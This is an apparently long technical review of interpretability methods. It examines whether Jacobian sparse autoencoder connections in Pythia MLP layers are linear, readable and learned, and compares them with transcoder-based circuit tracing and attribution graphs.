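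More inputs allow more such interactions. A linear function of 32 inputs has one slope per input and a constant, or 33 coefficients in total. A function that is linear in each input separately can also include the product of every subset of inputs, for up to $2^{32}$ coefficients, or about 4.3 billion. Both kinds of function could score perfectly on the single-latent tests, so those tests cannot distinguish between them.

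An MLP layer can compute products. Two neurons that squared their inputs would be enough, because

$$x_1 x_2 = \tfrac{1}{4}(x_1 + x_2)^2 - \tfrac{1}{4}(x_1 - x_2)^2$$

Each neuron is curved in $x_1$ and in $x_2$, but the curvatures cancel in the difference and only the interaction remains. GELU neurons don't square their inputs, though they do bend near zero in a similar way. In the notation used for the closed form of the Jacobian, the second derivatives of an active output latent are

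$$\frac{\partial^2 s_{y,i}}{\partial s_{x,j}\,\partial s_{x,m}} = \sum_\ell a_{i\ell}\,\phi''(z_\ell)\,b_{\ell j}\,b_{\ell m}$$

where $\phi''$ measures how sharply the activation function bends at each neuron. With $j = m$, this is the curvature of a single-latent curve, which Farnik and colleagues found to be tiny. With $j \neq m$, it is the interaction between two input latents, which their curves cannot detect. Each output latent has 32 curvatures and 496 interactions.

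Even if every interaction is small, changing many latents at once can have a large effect on the slopes. For example, if a neuron's input starts at 0, the slope of GELU there is 0.50. If each input latent moves the neuron's input by 0.05 per unit, up or down, lowering one latent by 1 changes the slope only to 0.46 or 0.54. But when Fillingham and colleagues keep a single connection, they set the other 31 latents to zero. If each of these latents had a value of 2.5, and each was equally likely to raise or lower the neuron's input, setting them all to zero typically moves the input by about 0.7. The slope is then about 0.98 or 0.02, so the neuron is almost fully on or off.

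The connection itself will usually change less than this, because it is a sum over thousands of neurons, and some get steeper while others flatten. But the calculation shows why a layer can look linear when one latent moves and nonlinear when they all move. It may also help explain why sparse Jacobians did not reliably produce good SCALAR scores.

Measuring the interactions would take fairly little compute. With 32 active latents on each side, there are $32^3 = 32{,}768$ second derivatives per token, and they are computed from the same quantities as the Jacobian. An even simpler test would be to change several input latents at once and compare the result with the sum of the effects the Jacobian predicts for each change.

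### The same pair on different tokens

The variation of a Jacobian entry from token to token provides indirect evidence about joint changes, because the other input latents are different each time. If the map were linear, apart from TopK, the entry for a given pair would be the same on every token where both latents are active. Farnik and colleagues recorded the entries over 10,000 web documents and calculated the standard deviation for each pair. Dividing a typical standard deviation by a typical absolute entry gives a rough measure of relative variation:

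| Trained JSAE | Tokens for the median pair | Median standard deviation | Relative variation, from medians | Relative variation, from means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m, layer 3 | 3 | 0.0022 | 25% | 30% |
| Pythia-160m, layer 7 | 2 | 0.0011 | 25% | 29% |
| Pythia-410m, layer 15 | 6 | 0.0003 | 38% | 46% |

At face value, the slopes are fairly stable. A connection with an average strength of 0.3 would typically vary by about 0.1 in either direction, so its average would be a usable summary. The variation is largest in Pythia-410m, the model that the 97.7% figure comes from.

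However, the median pair occurs on only 2 to 6 tokens, which is far too few to establish how much a slope varies. Two occurrences may come from the same repeated phrase, in which case their slopes would be nearly identical even if the connection weren't linear. Averaging over pairs doesn't solve this because it gives a pair with two occurrences the same weight as a pair with 10,000. Results for the common pairs alone would be much better evidence, and those pairs would also contribute most to a graph of the whole layer.

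If the curve for a pair of latents bent, its slope, which is the Jacobian entry, should depend on the value of the input latent. Farnik and colleagues expected to find a correlation between the two, but in 10,000 tokens on Pythia-70m, the correlations were mostly only around 0.1. This also fits with the connections being close to linear, although a weak correlation does not rule out that the slope depends on the other inputs.

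### Is the penalty responsible?

Straight curves could result from JSAE training or simply from making a small change to the input of a smooth layer. Farnik and colleagues report a noticeably higher share of linear functions for JSAEs than for ordinary SAEs, and conclude that JSAEs induce some additional linearity. Since the language model is frozen, the penalty can only change the directions along which the test moves the input and measures the output.

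It might do this by finding directions that avoid sharply bending neurons, but it might also just shrink the curves. Halving the length of an output latent's encoder vector halves both the slope and the curvature, so a slightly bent curve becomes flatter and easier to mistake for a straight line. Small second derivatives are ambiguous for the same reason. To separate the two effects, one could compare JSAEs with ordinary SAEs using only pairs with equally large slopes, or divide each curve's deviation from a straight line by its total rise.

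The neuron calculation suggests that most curves would be nearly straight even without the penalty. Changing one latent out of 32 rarely moves any neuron far enough to change its slope much, and this argument does not depend on how the dictionaries were trained.

### How linear whole MLP layers are

Measurements without SAEs show how nonlinear a layer is when its entire input varies as it does in real text. Whipp (2026), in *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?*, fitted the best linear map (with a constant term) from each MLP layer's inputs to its outputs and measured how much of the output variance it explained on new tokens. A score of 1 means the map reproduces the layer exactly, and a score of 0 means it does no better than always predicting the average output.

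In Pythia-160m, the scores ranged from 0.45 in layer 1 to 0.99 in layer 11. Layer 7, where Farnik and colleagues trained one of their JSAEs, scored 0.78, so no single linear map can account for the remaining 22% of the variance, whichever dictionaries describe the layer's inputs and outputs. GPT-2 has the same size and activation function as Pythia-160m, but its scores ranged from 0.996 in layer 2 to 0.22 in layer 8. Whipp concludes that linearity depends on what each layer has learned rather than on the architecture.

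These scores are compatible with 88% of the curves being straight, because each curve describes one input changing on one token, while the linear fit has to work for all inputs and all tokens at once. A high share of straight curves is therefore not enough to justify one fixed graph for a layer.

Whipp also tested whether the nonlinear part consists of simple products like $x_1 x_2$. Adding 16 learned product terms to the linear map improved the score by less than 0.01 in the median layer and by 0.036 in layer 7 of Pythia-160m. A handful of products therefore doesn't explain the nonlinear part, but a layer with tens of thousands of features could contain thousands of small products, and 16 terms would miss nearly all of them.

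Products and squares may be enough to approximate much simpler networks. *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form* (2025) derives the best quadratic approximation of an MLP for normally distributed inputs. In networks trained to recognise handwritten digits, the quadratic explained well over 95% of the variance. The paper leaves transformers to future work.

Explained variance is also an imperfect guide to how much a linear approximation's errors affect the model's predictions. Balogh (2026), in *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted*, replaced one MLP layer at a time with its best linear approximation and measured the increase in perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text worse. In Pythia-160m, perplexity rose by 8.6% for layer 5 and 117.9% for layer 2, though Whipp's scores for these layers are much closer, at 0.74 and 0.66. The small part of the output that a linear map misses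 can evidently matter much more in one layer than in another.

Among the six layers of Pythia-410m that Balogh tested, the penalty ranged from 3.1% for layer 12 to 28.6% for layer 6. Balogh did not test layer 15, which is where the 97.7% figure comes from. If layer 15 resembles layer 12, it may be one of the easier layers for a method that relies on linearity.

The need for nonlinearity also varies across tokens. In GPT-2 models, Balogh found that the linear approximation was almost as good as the real layer for most tokens and much worse for a few. Token identity did not predict which ones. A list of words that seemed to need the nonlinear layer in one set of Wikipedia articles was nearly useless in another, with a correlation of 0.04. If Pythia behaves similarly, an average over millions of pairs could look excellent even though the Jacobian is misleading on the few tokens where a linear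 map approximates the MLP layer poorly.

### Skip transcoders

Another way to deal with the linear part of an MLP layer is to model it separately. A transcoder is a wide, sparsely active network trained to reproduce an MLP layer's output from its input. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, added a linear path that bypasses the sparse latents:

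$$f(\mathbf{x}) = \mathbf{W}_2\,\mathrm{TopK}(\mathbf{W}_1\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_1) + \mathbf{W}_{\text{skip}}\,\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_2$$

Here $\mathbf{W}_1$ and $\mathbf{W}_2$ belong to the transcoder, not the language model. The transcoder includes $\mathbf{W}_{\text{skip}}$ because 32 active latents can only produce changes in 32 directions, whereas an MLP layer responds to changes in many more. $\mathbf{W}_{\text{skip}}$ is not limited to 32 directions.

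On Pythia-160m, replacing the MLP layer with an ordinary transcoder raised the model's prediction loss by 1.23% with $k = 32$ and by 1.46% with $k = 64$. With a skip transcoder, the increases were 0.73% and 0.59%. The ordinary transcoder should have done better with more active latents, not worse, so the exact size of the skip transcoder's advantage is uncertain. The skip transcoder's latents were at least as easy to interpret. Paulo and colleagues believe the linear path means the latents don't have to reproduce the layer's linear map, but they leave a comparison with a directly calculated linear approximation to future work.

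Their result fits with Whipp's finding that much of what an MLP layer does is linear, and suggests that the linear part is hard to express with a few latents. A JSAE has no separate path for the linear part, so its connections have to describe both the linear and nonlinear parts. By contrast, the connections in attribution graphs built from transcoders are exactly linear by construction.

This raises the possibility that JSAE connections mostly describe the linear part. If $\mathbf{W}^*$ is the best linear approximation of the layer, then each pair of latents has a fixed connection strength

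$$w_{ij} = \big(\mathbf{W}_y^{\text{enc}}\,\mathbf{W}^*\,\mathbf{W}_x^{\text{dec}}\big)_{ij}$$

that one can calculate without running the model on any particular token. If the Jacobian entries stay close to these values, one graph could serve for the whole layer, but it would say little about the nonlinear computation that makes some layers so costly to replace. If the entries often differ from them, the differences would show where the nonlinearity matters, and a graph would have to change with the context.

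## Whether the connections are readable and learned by the model

A graph of latents is useful only if people can read the connections as well as the latents. A latent is readable if a short description, such as "Polish surnames", predicts when it is active. A connection also needs an explanation of why one latent should activate the other. Suppose a latent for Polish surnames strengthens an output latent that makes Polish cities more likely as the next word. The connection has an obvious meaning, because the model is using a name to predict a place. If the same latent strengthened an output latent for cooking terms, both latents would be readable, but the connection would make no sense.

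### Interpretability scores

Farnik and colleagues scored individual latents with a test called fuzzing. One language model reads the passages on which a latent is most active and describes what they have in common. Another model receives that description and a set of passages with some tokens highlighted, and has to judge in which passages the latent is active on the highlighted tokens. Its accuracy indicates how well the description fits the latent.

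JSAE latents scored about as well as ordinary ones on fuzzing in every odd-numbered layer of Pythia-410m and every layer of Pythia-70m, so the Jacobian penalty doesn't seem to make latents harder to describe. But fuzzing tests one latent at a time and doesn't use the Jacobian, so a pair of dictionaries with meaningless connections could get the same score.

### The strongest pairs

Farnik and colleagues looked at connections directly by taking the 32 pairs of latents with the highest mean absolute Jacobian entries in their 10,000 web documents. For each pair, they kept the 16-token passages with the largest entries.

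Activations and Jacobian entries had correlations of only about 0.1, so a latent's connection is not necessarily strongest in the passages where the latent is most active. For each passage, Farnik and colleagues therefore recorded the values of the Jacobian entry, the input latent and the output latent.

The paper shows five of the 32 pairs, all from layer 15 of Pythia-410m, with 12 passages each. The last column below, which is not in the paper, is the Jacobian entry times the input latent, divided by the output latent. This is the share of the output that the connection would supply if its slope stayed constant down to zero.

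| What the latents respond to | Jacobian entry | Input latent | Output latent | Share of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "didn", "couldn" and similar tokens before "'t" | 0.39–0.40 | 17–22 | 5.7–7.4 | 113–125% |
| "there", and verbs such as "may" after it | 0.33 | 0.5–7.6 | 4.5–5.0 | 3–55% |
| Parts of German names | 0.27–0.28 | 1.1–3.5 | 0.6–1.4 | 33–114% |
| "non-" | 0.25 | 15–18 | 3.6–4.4 | 101–109% |
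| Food service | 0.23 | 1.0–5.8 | 0.9–3.4 | 8–57% |

The shares are approximate because the paper gives the maximum of each quantity in a passage, and the three maxima can fall on different tokens. A share above 100% means the other inputs and the constant terms together lower the output.

For "didn't" and "non-", the single connection accounts for the whole output latent, so it is a good summary of where the output comes from. The "there" pair has the second-largest Jacobian entries in the table, but in ten of the 12 passages its input latent is only weakly active and supplies at most 16% of the output. Most of the output latent's value in those passages must come from other inputs or from constant terms, so the connection does not explain why the latent is active. Ranking connections by contribution, as Fillingham and colleagues do to decide which to cut, would put this pair much lower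 in those passages.

The passages also don't show how often the input latent is active without the output latent. A Jacobian entry is non-zero only when both latents are active, and Farnik and colleagues kept only passages with a non-zero entry. If the input latent usually activates without the output latent, a description like "negative contractions produce this output" would be badly incomplete.

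### Copying or computing

In four of the five pairs, one description covers both latents. For example, the latents in the "didn't" pair are both active on the token just before "'t". The layer may be passing a feature through at a different strength. The "non-" pair seems to fit this best, since the output latent's activation is almost exactly a quarter of the input latent's in every passage.

It could also mean that the layer does something useful which these passages cannot show. An MLP layer processes each token separately, so an input latent can only affect output latents on its own token. Suppose the input latent represents "this is the first part of a negative contraction" and the output latent represents "the next token is probably 't". Predicting the next token from the current one is a small but real computation. However, both latents would be active on "didn" and "couldn", so their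 passages would look the same.

Comparing decoder vectors could help distinguish the two cases. If the output latent's decoder vector points in nearly the same direction as the input latent's, the layer is strengthening a feature already there. If it points in the opposite direction, the layer is removing the feature, and if the directions are unrelated, the layer is adding something new. One could also check which next tokens the output latent makes more likely. The paper reports neither test for these pairs.

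Of the pairs in the table, the "there" pair is the best candidate for a computation. Its input latent is weakly active on "there" and strongly active on "may" or "would" just after it, while the output latent is active on both kinds of token. Perhaps the layer combines this input with another latent for "there" to represent the whole phrase. Checking this would require looking at all the strong inputs to the output latent together, but the study looks at one pair at a time.

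Farnik and colleagues describe the pairs as generally interpretable, but they call the problem of interpreting them properly "very subtle and complex" and leave it to future work. No later study seems to have taken it up. Five examples chosen from the 32 strongest pairs, in dictionaries with 65,536 latents each, show that some connections join interpretable latents, but they give almost no information about the typical connection.

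### Splitting and absorption

Even a readable pair can misrepresent the model if the dictionaries divide its features oddly. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, studied this problem with features for the first letter of a word. In one SAE for Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google, they found two latents for words starting with L, one for lowercase and one for capital L. This is the feature splitting described earlier. They do not consider it a serious problem, because both latents are easy to find and describe.

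However, splitting a latent in two adds edges to the graph, and the Jacobian penalty doesn't discourage this if only one of the two is active on any given token. With a larger dictionary, each token's graph could stay equally sparse while the whole layer's graph keeps growing.

Feature absorption, in which a latent for a specific feature absorbs a more general one, is harder to notice. Chanin and colleagues found a latent that is active on most tokens starting with S but not on "short". A latent specific to "short" is active there instead, and its decoder vector includes a small component in the "starts with S" direction. When they removed that component, the "short" latent no longer had a significant effect on the model's ability to name the first letter.

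SAEs learn absorption because it lets them represent the same information with fewer active latents. The word "short" always starts with S, so one latent can represent both the word and its first letter. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including TopK SAEs, and it was more common in wider dictionaries and in those with fewer active latents.

In a graph of connections, absorption hides the edge from the "starts with S" latent on every token where a more specific latent fires instead. It also adds edges, because each specific latent needs its own connection to whatever the model computes from the first letter. Chanin and colleagues warn that a circuit may therefore need many more latents than expected.

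Farnik and colleagues mention absorption as a reason to doubt that ordinary SAEs reflect the model's computation, but they don't measure it in JSAEs. The Jacobian penalty could even make it worse. Suppose that an MLP layer passes on "starts with S" and "short" separately, each with a slope of 1, and that the two directions are perpendicular. On the token "short", the Jacobian with separate latents is

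$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

and its absolute entries sum to 2. Now let each dictionary merge the two features into one latent, whose decoder vector is the sum of the two directions scaled to length 1:

$$\mathbf{d} = \frac{\mathbf{d}_{\text{S}} + \mathbf{d}_{\text{short}}}{\sqrt{2}}$$

If the output latent's encoder vector matches its decoder vector, the Jacobian has a single entry of

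$$\tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\cdot\tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}} + \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\cdot\tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}} = 1$$

The penalty has halved, and the graph now has one edge, from "short" to "short", and doesn't show the first letter. The calculation leaves out the latents that would take the free places in the top 32, which would have connections of their own. It still shows that absorption can produce both a sparser Jacobian and a readable pair. We would expect absorption to produce a pair whose two ends have the same narrow description, like "non-", but we would also see such a pair if the layer really does pass the feature on.

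### A control with random weights

Readable examples are easy to misjudge, so a more systematic test is to check whether the connections depend on what the model has learned. This test also helps assess the objection that JSAEs make the autoencoders' computation sparse, not the language model's. If the SAEs could produce sparse connections by themselves, they should do so for any MLP layer, including one that computes nothing useful.

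Farnik and colleagues tested this by training both an ordinary pair of SAEs and a JSAE on Pythia models with randomly re-initialised weights. They counted the large Jacobian entries as before and compared the counts with those for the trained models in layer 15 of Pythia-410m and layer 3 of Pythia-70m.

The Jacobian was sparser in the trained models than in the random ones for both kinds of SAE. The difference was fairly small with ordinary SAEs, but the Jacobian penalty reduced the number of large entries much more in the trained models. The same training method and kind of dictionary therefore gave quite different results depending on the model's weights, which is good evidence against the strongest version of the objection.

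The result is more striking beside that of Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, three of whom also worked on JSAEs. They trained ordinary TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on several randomised versions of each:

- the model at the start of its training
- a model with every weight matrix replaced by random numbers with the same mean and variance
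- the same, but with the trained token embeddings (the vectors for each token at the input) left in place
- as a control, the trained model with a new random vector for every occurrence of a token

In Pythia-6.9b, the fuzzing scores for the trained and randomised models overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. So fuzzing scores can be high even when the model has learned nothing.

Heap and colleagues suggest that random layers preserve, or even increase, the sparse structure already present in text. If "serendipitous" always enters the model as the same vector, a random network turns it into another consistent vector, and an SAE can find an easily described latent for it. They measured how widely each latent's activation was spread across tokens. In the trained models the spread increased in later layers, as one would expect if the features became more abstract. In the randomised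 models it stayed low, with many latents responding to only one or a few tokens.

On this comparison, the Jacobian is a better sign of learning than fuzzing, but two details complicate the contrast. Heap and colleagues trained their SAEs on the residual stream, while JSAEs are trained on the inputs and outputs of MLP layers. They also found that randomised versions of small models such as Pythia-70m had relatively low fuzzing scores, so fuzzing does distinguish trained from randomised models to some extent at the sizes where Farnik and colleagues ran their control. Fuzzing scores for JSAEs on the random models would allow a direct comparison.

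### What could make a trained layer look sparser

Counting entries above a threshold is a problem here too, because the entries for trained and random layers may differ in overall size for reasons unrelated to sparsity. Comparing norms would help, but the paper doesn't do this for the random models. It also doesn't specify how the random weights were drawn, which matters because, as Heap and colleagues point out, a trained model's weights can have very different norms from its initial weights.

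Activation scale could also affect training, because it changes the relative weight of the Jacobian penalty. If the penalty was effectively weaker for the random models, it would have reduced their Jacobians less even if an equally sparse solution existed. Comparing the models at equal reconstruction quality would avoid this.

Randomising the whole transformer changes both the MLP layer and the text representations that reach it. In a trained model, the input SAE can find abstract features that earlier layers have computed, whereas in a random one it mostly finds tokens. A better control would keep the trained model and randomise only the MLP layer. The input SAE would then have the same features to find, so any loss of sparsity would come from randomising that layer.

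Even if the control passes all these tests, it would show only that training produces sparse connections, and those connections could still be simple. A layer that has learned only to strengthen some features and weaken others has a very sparse Jacobian when the two dictionaries match, as in the earlier example of a layer that copies its input. A random layer scrambles the directions, so its Jacobian would be denser. The control therefore can't distinguish a layer that only strengthens or weakens features from one that combines them into new ones, and most of the published pairs are consistent with either.

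### Random dictionaries

A different kind of baseline keeps the trained model and restricts the SAE. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B while holding some of the SAEs' parts at or near random values. In the mildest version, each decoder vector had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. A BatchTopK SAE trained this way had an average interpretability score of 0.88, compared with 0.90 for a fully trained one. It also did about as well when the researchers used it to edit facts, such as the country the model associates with Paris.

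These decoder vectors are not fully random, because training can still move them considerably towards real features. A vector with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction can have a similarity of up to 0.6 to some other direction, such as that of a real feature. Two random vectors in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of only around 0.02. When the decoder vectors were completely fixed, the factual editing score fell from 0.72–0.74 to 0.57–0.62. The results still weaken the evidence from interpretability scores. If a heavily restricted dictionary loses only 0.02, the similar scores of JSAEs and ordinary SAEs show little more than that the penalty did no obvious harm.

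Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features, and the results are somewhat more favorable to JSAEs. When some features were much more common than others, three types of SAE recovered only 7–9% of the features, while the TopK SAE, which JSAEs use, recovered 43%. At that rate, a JSAE's dictionary would still lack latents for more than half of the features, so its graph couldn't include their connections.

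They did not test JSAEs, where their baselines would be especially informative. One could fix the decoder vectors of both dictionaries at random directions, train only the encoders with the Jacobian penalty, and compare the result with a full JSAE at the same reconstruction quality. If the random directions gave an equally sparse Jacobian, the penalty would not be finding the directions in which the model computes. If the full JSAE's Jacobian were much sparser, that would support JSAEs more strongly than the interpretability scores do, because it would be evidence about the connections themselves.

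## How Jacobian connections compare with transcoder tracing

A JSAE keeps the original MLP layer. Circuit tracing, which follows features through a whole model, usually replaces the MLP layers with transcoders. This makes the connections between transcoder latents exactly linear on a given prompt, while JSAE connections are only approximately linear. However, the transcoders may compute the same outputs in a different way from the original MLP layers, and the resulting graph describes the transcoders' computation.

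### Connection strength between transcoders

A transcoder has the same shape as an SAE. Dunefsky and colleagues write it as

$$\mathbf{z} = \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathbf{W}_{\text{enc}}\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \mathrm{TC}(\mathbf{x}) = \mathbf{W}_{\text{dec}}\mathbf{z} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$$

where $\mathbf{x}$ is the MLP input and $\mathbf{z}$ holds the latents. The difference from an SAE is in the loss, which compares the result with the MLP layer's output rather than with $\mathbf{x}$:

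$$\mathcal{L} = \|\mathrm{MLP}(\mathbf{x}) - \mathrm{TC}(\mathbf{x})\|_2^2 + \lambda_1\|\mathbf{z}\|_1$$

Like an SAE latent, each transcoder latent $i$ has an encoder vector $\mathbf{e}_i$ and a decoder vector $\mathbf{d}_i$. The transcoder's encoder reads the layer's input and its decoder writes to the layer's output, so each latent represents a step of computation with a condition on the input and an effect on the output.

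The strength of a connection between two transcoders follows from the residual stream being a sum. Suppose that transcoders have replaced all the MLP layers. The input to a later layer is then the token embedding, plus what the attention heads wrote, plus a term $z_i\mathbf{d}_i$ for every active latent in every earlier transcoder. A latent $m$ in the later layer takes the dot product of this whole sum with its encoder vector $\mathbf{e}_m$. The dot product of a sum is the sum of the dot products, so the part that comes directly from latent $i$ is

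$$z_i\,(\mathbf{d}_i \cdot \mathbf{e}_m)$$

The activation $z_i$ changes from token to token. The dot product, known as the virtual weight, depends only on trained weights and is the same on every input. With a virtual weight of 0.5, an activation of 4 always adds 2 to the later latent's value before its ReLU. (The formula leaves out normalisation, which rescales the sum by a different factor on each token.)

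Because the virtual weight doesn't depend on the input, researchers can use it to find what a latent responds to without running the model on any text. Dunefsky and colleagues took the dot product of one latent's encoder vector with the embedding of every token in GPT-2 Small's vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", which are endings of European surnames, mostly Polish.

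The corresponding contribution in a JSAE is $s_{x,j}J_{ij}$. Both factors change with the token, because the Jacobian contains the slopes of the original neurons. Dunefsky and colleagues object to all gradients between SAE latents on either side of an MLP layer for this reason.

A JSAE connection links the input of one MLP layer to the output of the same layer, whereas a transcoder connection links one MLP layer to a later one. With transcoders, the nonlinear step of each MLP layer takes place inside the latents.

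### A small computation described both ways

Suppose an MLP layer has two ReLU neurons and computes

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$$

When neither input is negative, $y$ is the larger of the two. Let the JSAE have one input latent for $x_1$, one for $x_2$, and an output latent equal to $y$. Its closed-form Jacobian, with neuron slopes $\phi'_1$ and $\phi'_2$, is the row

$$J = (\phi'_1 - \phi'_2,\;\; \phi'_2)$$

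A transcoder that copies the two neurons has latents $t_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)$ and $t_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$. If two earlier latents, $u_1$ and $u_2$, write $x_1$ and $x_2$ into the residual stream, the virtual weights are 1 from $u_1$ to $t_1$, −1 from $u_1$ to $t_2$, and 1 from $u_2$ to $t_2$.

| | Token with $x = (3, 1)$ | Token with $x = (1, 3)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Output $y$ | 3 | 3 |
| JSAE Jacobian | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
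| Active transcoder latents | $t_1 = 3$ | $t_1 = 1$, $t_2 = 2$ |
| Contributions to them | $u_1 \to t_1$: 3 | $u_1 \to t_1$: 1, $u_1 \to t_2$: −1, $u_2 \to t_2$: 3 |

The JSAE description is shorter, with one connection per token, and it correctly identifies which input the output depends on. But the connection switches from one input to the other between tokens, and the graph doesn't show why. The average Jacobian, (0.5, 0.5), would be wrong for both tokens.

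The transcoder needs three connections on the second token, and two of them cancel because raising $u_1$ raises $t_1$ and lowers $t_2$ by the same amount. But the same virtual weights work for both tokens, and the weight of −1 explains the switch, since $u_1$ suppresses $t_2$ until $x_2$ is larger. On the first token, however, $t_2$ is inactive, so a graph of the active latents would omit the comparison there too.

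### Attribution graphs

At Anthropic, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used connections like these to draw attribution graphs, each of which traces how a model arrived at its next token on one prompt. They trained a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), whose latents read the residual stream at one layer and write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The reconstruction of layer $\ell$'s MLP output therefore adds up contributions from the latents $\mathbf{a}^{\ell'}$ of every layer up to $\ell$:

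$$\hat{\mathbf{y}}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} \mathbf{W}_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\,\mathbf{a}^{\ell'}$$

The extra decoders in a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) shorten the graphs, because several layers in a row often strengthen the same feature and a CLT can represent it once. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph from ordinary per-layer transcoders contained a path through seven Copenhagen latents. The CLT reduced that path to latents in layer 1.

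When the largest CLT for an 18-layer model replaced all its MLP layers, the most likely next token stayed the same on only about half of the test prompts. To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore add the CLT's error at each layer and token as a constant, so the activations exactly match the real model's. They also freeze the attention patterns and normalisation denominators at their values on that prompt.

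After this, the only nonlinear steps left are the activation functions of the latents. The value of a latent $t$ before its activation function is a sum over the earlier nodes:

$$h_t = \sum_s a_s\,w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of node $s$. The weight $w_{s \to t}$ adds up all the linear routes from $s$ to $t$, either straight along the residual stream or through attention heads. The straight route is the virtual weight and never changes. The routes through attention depend on the frozen patterns, so they differ between prompts. An attribution graph is thus exactly linear on its own prompt, but even its weights are only partly independent of the input.

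Linearity in a JSAE is an empirical finding about the model, whereas an attribution graph is linear by construction, so its linearity provides no evidence about the model. Testing the graph requires changing the real model and checking the graph's predictions. When Ameisen and colleagues removed latents one at a time, the predicted influence of one latent on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect. One layer after a change, the responses of the replacement model and the real model had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over further layers.

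Freezing attention leaves out why a head attends where it does. If a prompt mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends in "Aunt", the graph traces the prediction "Sally" to the earlier "Sally", but not to the match between the two occurrences of "Aunt" that caused the head to attend there. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later added explanations of attention patterns to the graphs. The graphs also leave out latents that other latents have suppressed, like $t_2$ in the small example, unless a researcher already suspects they matter.

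In 2026, researchers extended transcoder tracing well beyond its original setting, but nothing comparable exists for JSAEs. *CLT-Forge* (2026) is a software library for training CLTs and building the graphs, and *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies per-layer transcoders to a version of Gemma 3 that processes both images and text. *DifFRACT* (2026) describes transcoders for all 32 MLP layers of an image generator, FLUX.1[schnell]. When transcoders replaced every MLP layer without error correction, the generated images kept the same composition and style, though fine details changed.

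### Pruning and interference weights

A transcoder's loss limits the number of active latents but not the number of connections between them, so each active latent has some effect on nearly every later one, as with ordinary SAEs. Ameisen and colleagues report that a graph of these effects can have millions of edges even for a short prompt.

Transcoder tracing prunes each graph to the nodes and edges with the most influence on the output. This typically removes about nine in ten nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by 20%. For one prompt about an acronym, the default setting kept 55 nodes with a completeness score of 0.70, while a looser setting kept 236 nodes with a score of 0.87. The score is roughly the share of the important nodes' inputs that comes from known sources rather than from error terms or pruned nodes. A pruned graph can still have tens of thousands of edges.

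Because of interference, listing each latent's largest virtual weights is not a reliable substitute for tracing individual prompts. Millions of latents share a residual stream with far fewer dimensions, so many pairs have large virtual weights for no functional reason, including pairs that are never active together. According to *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025), avoiding these weights was the main reason for studying attribution graphs.

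One remedy is to multiply each virtual weight $V_{ij}$, from latent $i$ to latent $j$, by a measure of how strongly the two are active together:

$$V_{ij}^{\text{TWERA}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_j a_i]}{\mathbb{E}[a_j]}\,V_{ij}$$

In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, this removed many unrelated concepts from the top connections of a latent that makes the model name a game. But it also moved some connections with extremely small virtual weights to the top, so the ranking depended heavily on which latents occur together, not just on how they connect.

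In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) measured how much of the problem filtering can solve. They rewrote a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters as about 331 million virtual weights between tokens, positions, transcoder latents and outputs. The largest direct weight from the token "IN" to any output was to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. Removing the 70% of weights with the least effect on the output raised the loss by only 0.01 nats.

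Most of the interference is therefore easy to remove, but 30% of 331 million is still about 99 million weights, 34 times the number of original parameters. Nearly half of the weights in a random sample were helpful on average, meaning that removing them would make predictions worse. Turner and colleagues conclude that a better filter would not help much and that a different set of features, in which fewer connections matter, is more promising.

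This is a good argument for selecting features partly by how sparsely they connect, as JSAE training does. Transcoder researchers have also tried masking connections during training. JSAEs automatically avoid one kind of interference, because the Jacobian entry for two latents that are never active together is always zero, but they can still have useless connections between active latents.

### Nodes, errors and chains

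The main differences between the methods are these:

| | JSAE | Transcoders, including CLTs |
|---|---|---|
| What training makes sparse | The latents on both sides of the MLP layer and the Jacobian between them | The latents inside the replacement layer |
| What a node means | A feature present in the layer's input or output | A step of computation, with a condition and an effect |
| The original MLP layer | Stays in place, inside every connection | A trained substitute takes its place |
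| Sources of error | Two reconstructions, and slopes that change when latents change a lot | One approximation of the output, which may use a different mechanism |
| Chains across layers | Only with an added link between each layer's output dictionary and the next layer's input dictionary | Built in, through the residual stream and frozen attention |

According to Farnik and colleagues, a transcoder latent indicates that a layer performs some computation related to a concept, while a JSAE indicates which few input features the layer used to compute an output feature.

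Following a feature through two JSAE layers would require connecting the first layer's output latents to the second layer's input latents. The dot product between decoder and encoder vectors would work here too, since the direct route between them passes only through the residual stream. However, the Jacobian penalty doesn't act on these connections, so they would probably be dense. Each layer would also add two reconstruction errors instead of one.

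### Matching the outputs with a different mechanism

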